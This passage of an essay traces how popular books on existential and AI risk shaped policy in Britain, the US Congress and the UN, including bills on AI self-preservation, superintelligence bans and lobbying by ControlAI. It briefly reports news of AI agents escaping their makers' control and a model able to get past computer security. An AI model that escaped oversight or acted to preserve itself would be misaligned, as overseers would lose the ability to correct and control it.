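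Ord probably had more effect as an adviser. He wrote a short essay on existential risk for the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report* in 2020. In June 2021 he co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The report recommended that the government appoint a chief risk officer.

That December *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report, also recommended a government chief risk officer. Rees was a member of the committee, so one of the popular writers discussed here helped to write an official report. The matching recommendation is better evidence of influence than Johnson's quotation, but banks had employed chief risk officers for years, and peers could easily have taken the idea from them. The government appointed a head of resilience instead.

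COVID-19 makes this evidence harder to interpret. The Lords set up the committee in the first year of the pandemic, when it was already obvious that Britain had prepared badly for a disaster. Ord's book may have persuaded some officials to think about dangers worse than COVID-19, but it's unlikely to be the reason they were thinking about disasters in the first place.

The UN began using similar language in the same period. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Secretary-General António Guterres called for work to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and proposed an envoy and a declaration for future generations. Governments adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to a longer agreement that warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks".

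The phrase "existential risks" is closer to Ord's vocabulary than to ordinary diplomatic language, but concern for future generations is much older than his work. In the first line of the 1945 UN Charter, the UN's founders promised to save "succeeding generations" from war, and UNESCO adopted a declaration on responsibilities to future generations in 1997. The 2024 declaration is also not binding, so any influence Ord had on its wording did not oblige anyone to act.

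The American Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act had more practical force. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced it in June 2022, and Congress included it in a defence law that December. It requires the government to assess the risk from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies, and to plan for civilians' survival. The list is close to those in both *The Precipice* and the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but nothing public shows that either senator took it from a book.

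### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress and Parliament

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, has made the clearest official use of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He held it up at a congressional hearing, recommended it and said its title told people everything. He then developed a bill in consultation with Soares, according to his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*.

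The bill would pay for research and for a federal programme to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation in AI systems, which is far less than the international ban the book calls for. Sherman thinks a pause in AI research is unlikely and wants to "start spending a few million" on defence. Although the bill targets self-awareness, the book's argument doesn't depend on it, since an AI could pursue dangerous goals without being self-aware.

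Sherman was also easy to persuade. Years before the book came out, he had told colleagues that engineered intelligence might be a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. The book gave him a striking title and contact with an author, but he was already worried about the issue.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something much closer to the book's remedy, apparently without relying on the book. In February 2026 he warned the Senate that people could lose control of AI. His speech, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026), cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of AI companies and some researchers he had met in California. He spent much more time on jobs than on this risk, and called for a halt to new data centres. The draft bill that followed, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), also opens with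 warnings from experts and industry leaders.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to do so. The summary from Sanders's office includes prison sentences of up to 20 years and a policy of seeking agreements to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably support the proposal, but a ban was no longer an unusual idea by then, because the Future of Life Institute had published a widely signed call for one in October 2025.

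News about AI offers another explanation. Common Dreams reported that the bill followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their makers' control, and Sanders said there was a frightening new story nearly every day. A news report on Rep. Min's website describes House members worrying about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it could get past ordinary computer security. Such news can alarm politicians who haven't read the book, though those who have may take the news more seriously.

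Britain's House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax based his question on a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might escape human control. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt asked what the government was doing to bring about an international moratorium. He began by thanking ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to ban superintelligence, for its support.

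ControlAI briefs politicians individually, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that politicians in London increasingly thought it should be. In a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, a former Defence Secretary compared the danger from superintelligence to that of nuclear war. Lord Hunt acknowledged the lobbying himself, so it explains his question more directly than the book does.

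### Access, money and a shared vocabulary

Émile Torres and other critics argue that longtermists gained influence through donors and private contacts, and that the books were mostly for show. There is a good deal of evidence for the first claim. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute also had access to senators before their book became a bestseller. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a Senate forum on AI in December 2023. His statement, which is on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, makes much the same case about losing control of AI as the book did almost two years later.

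In the two best cases, too, personal connections helped the work reach a president, and it did not need a mass audience first. Clinton heard about *The Cobra Event* from a scientist at an invitation-only gathering, and one of the *WarGames* writers came from a Hollywood family that knew the Reagans.

But access doesn't explain why the story worked when years of expert warnings had not, since computer specialists had access to the Pentagon long before 1983. A film could show Reagan in two hours what a successful attack might look like, and it gave him a question to put to a general. Donna Shalala, Clinton's health secretary, similarly opened an article about preparing for bioterrorism with *The Cobra Event*, presumably because the novel was easier to picture than a list of pathogens.

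It's also hard to separate the influence of lobbyists from that of the books. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes an hour-long session for senators with Hinton, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark. Tegmark had written a popular book about AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares's website quotes him calling their book the most important of the decade. If he convinced a senator, he did it in a private meeting, but he may have used arguments that he and others had spent years simplifying for general readers.

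Defenders of the books can reasonably say that they gave officials words for dangers that ordinary policy didn't cover, though the meanings of those words sometimes change. Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in an academic paper in 2002, and Ord's book brought it to a much wider audience. The American law of 2022 defines the term as the potential for human extinction, which leaves out the permanent dictatorships that Ord also counts.
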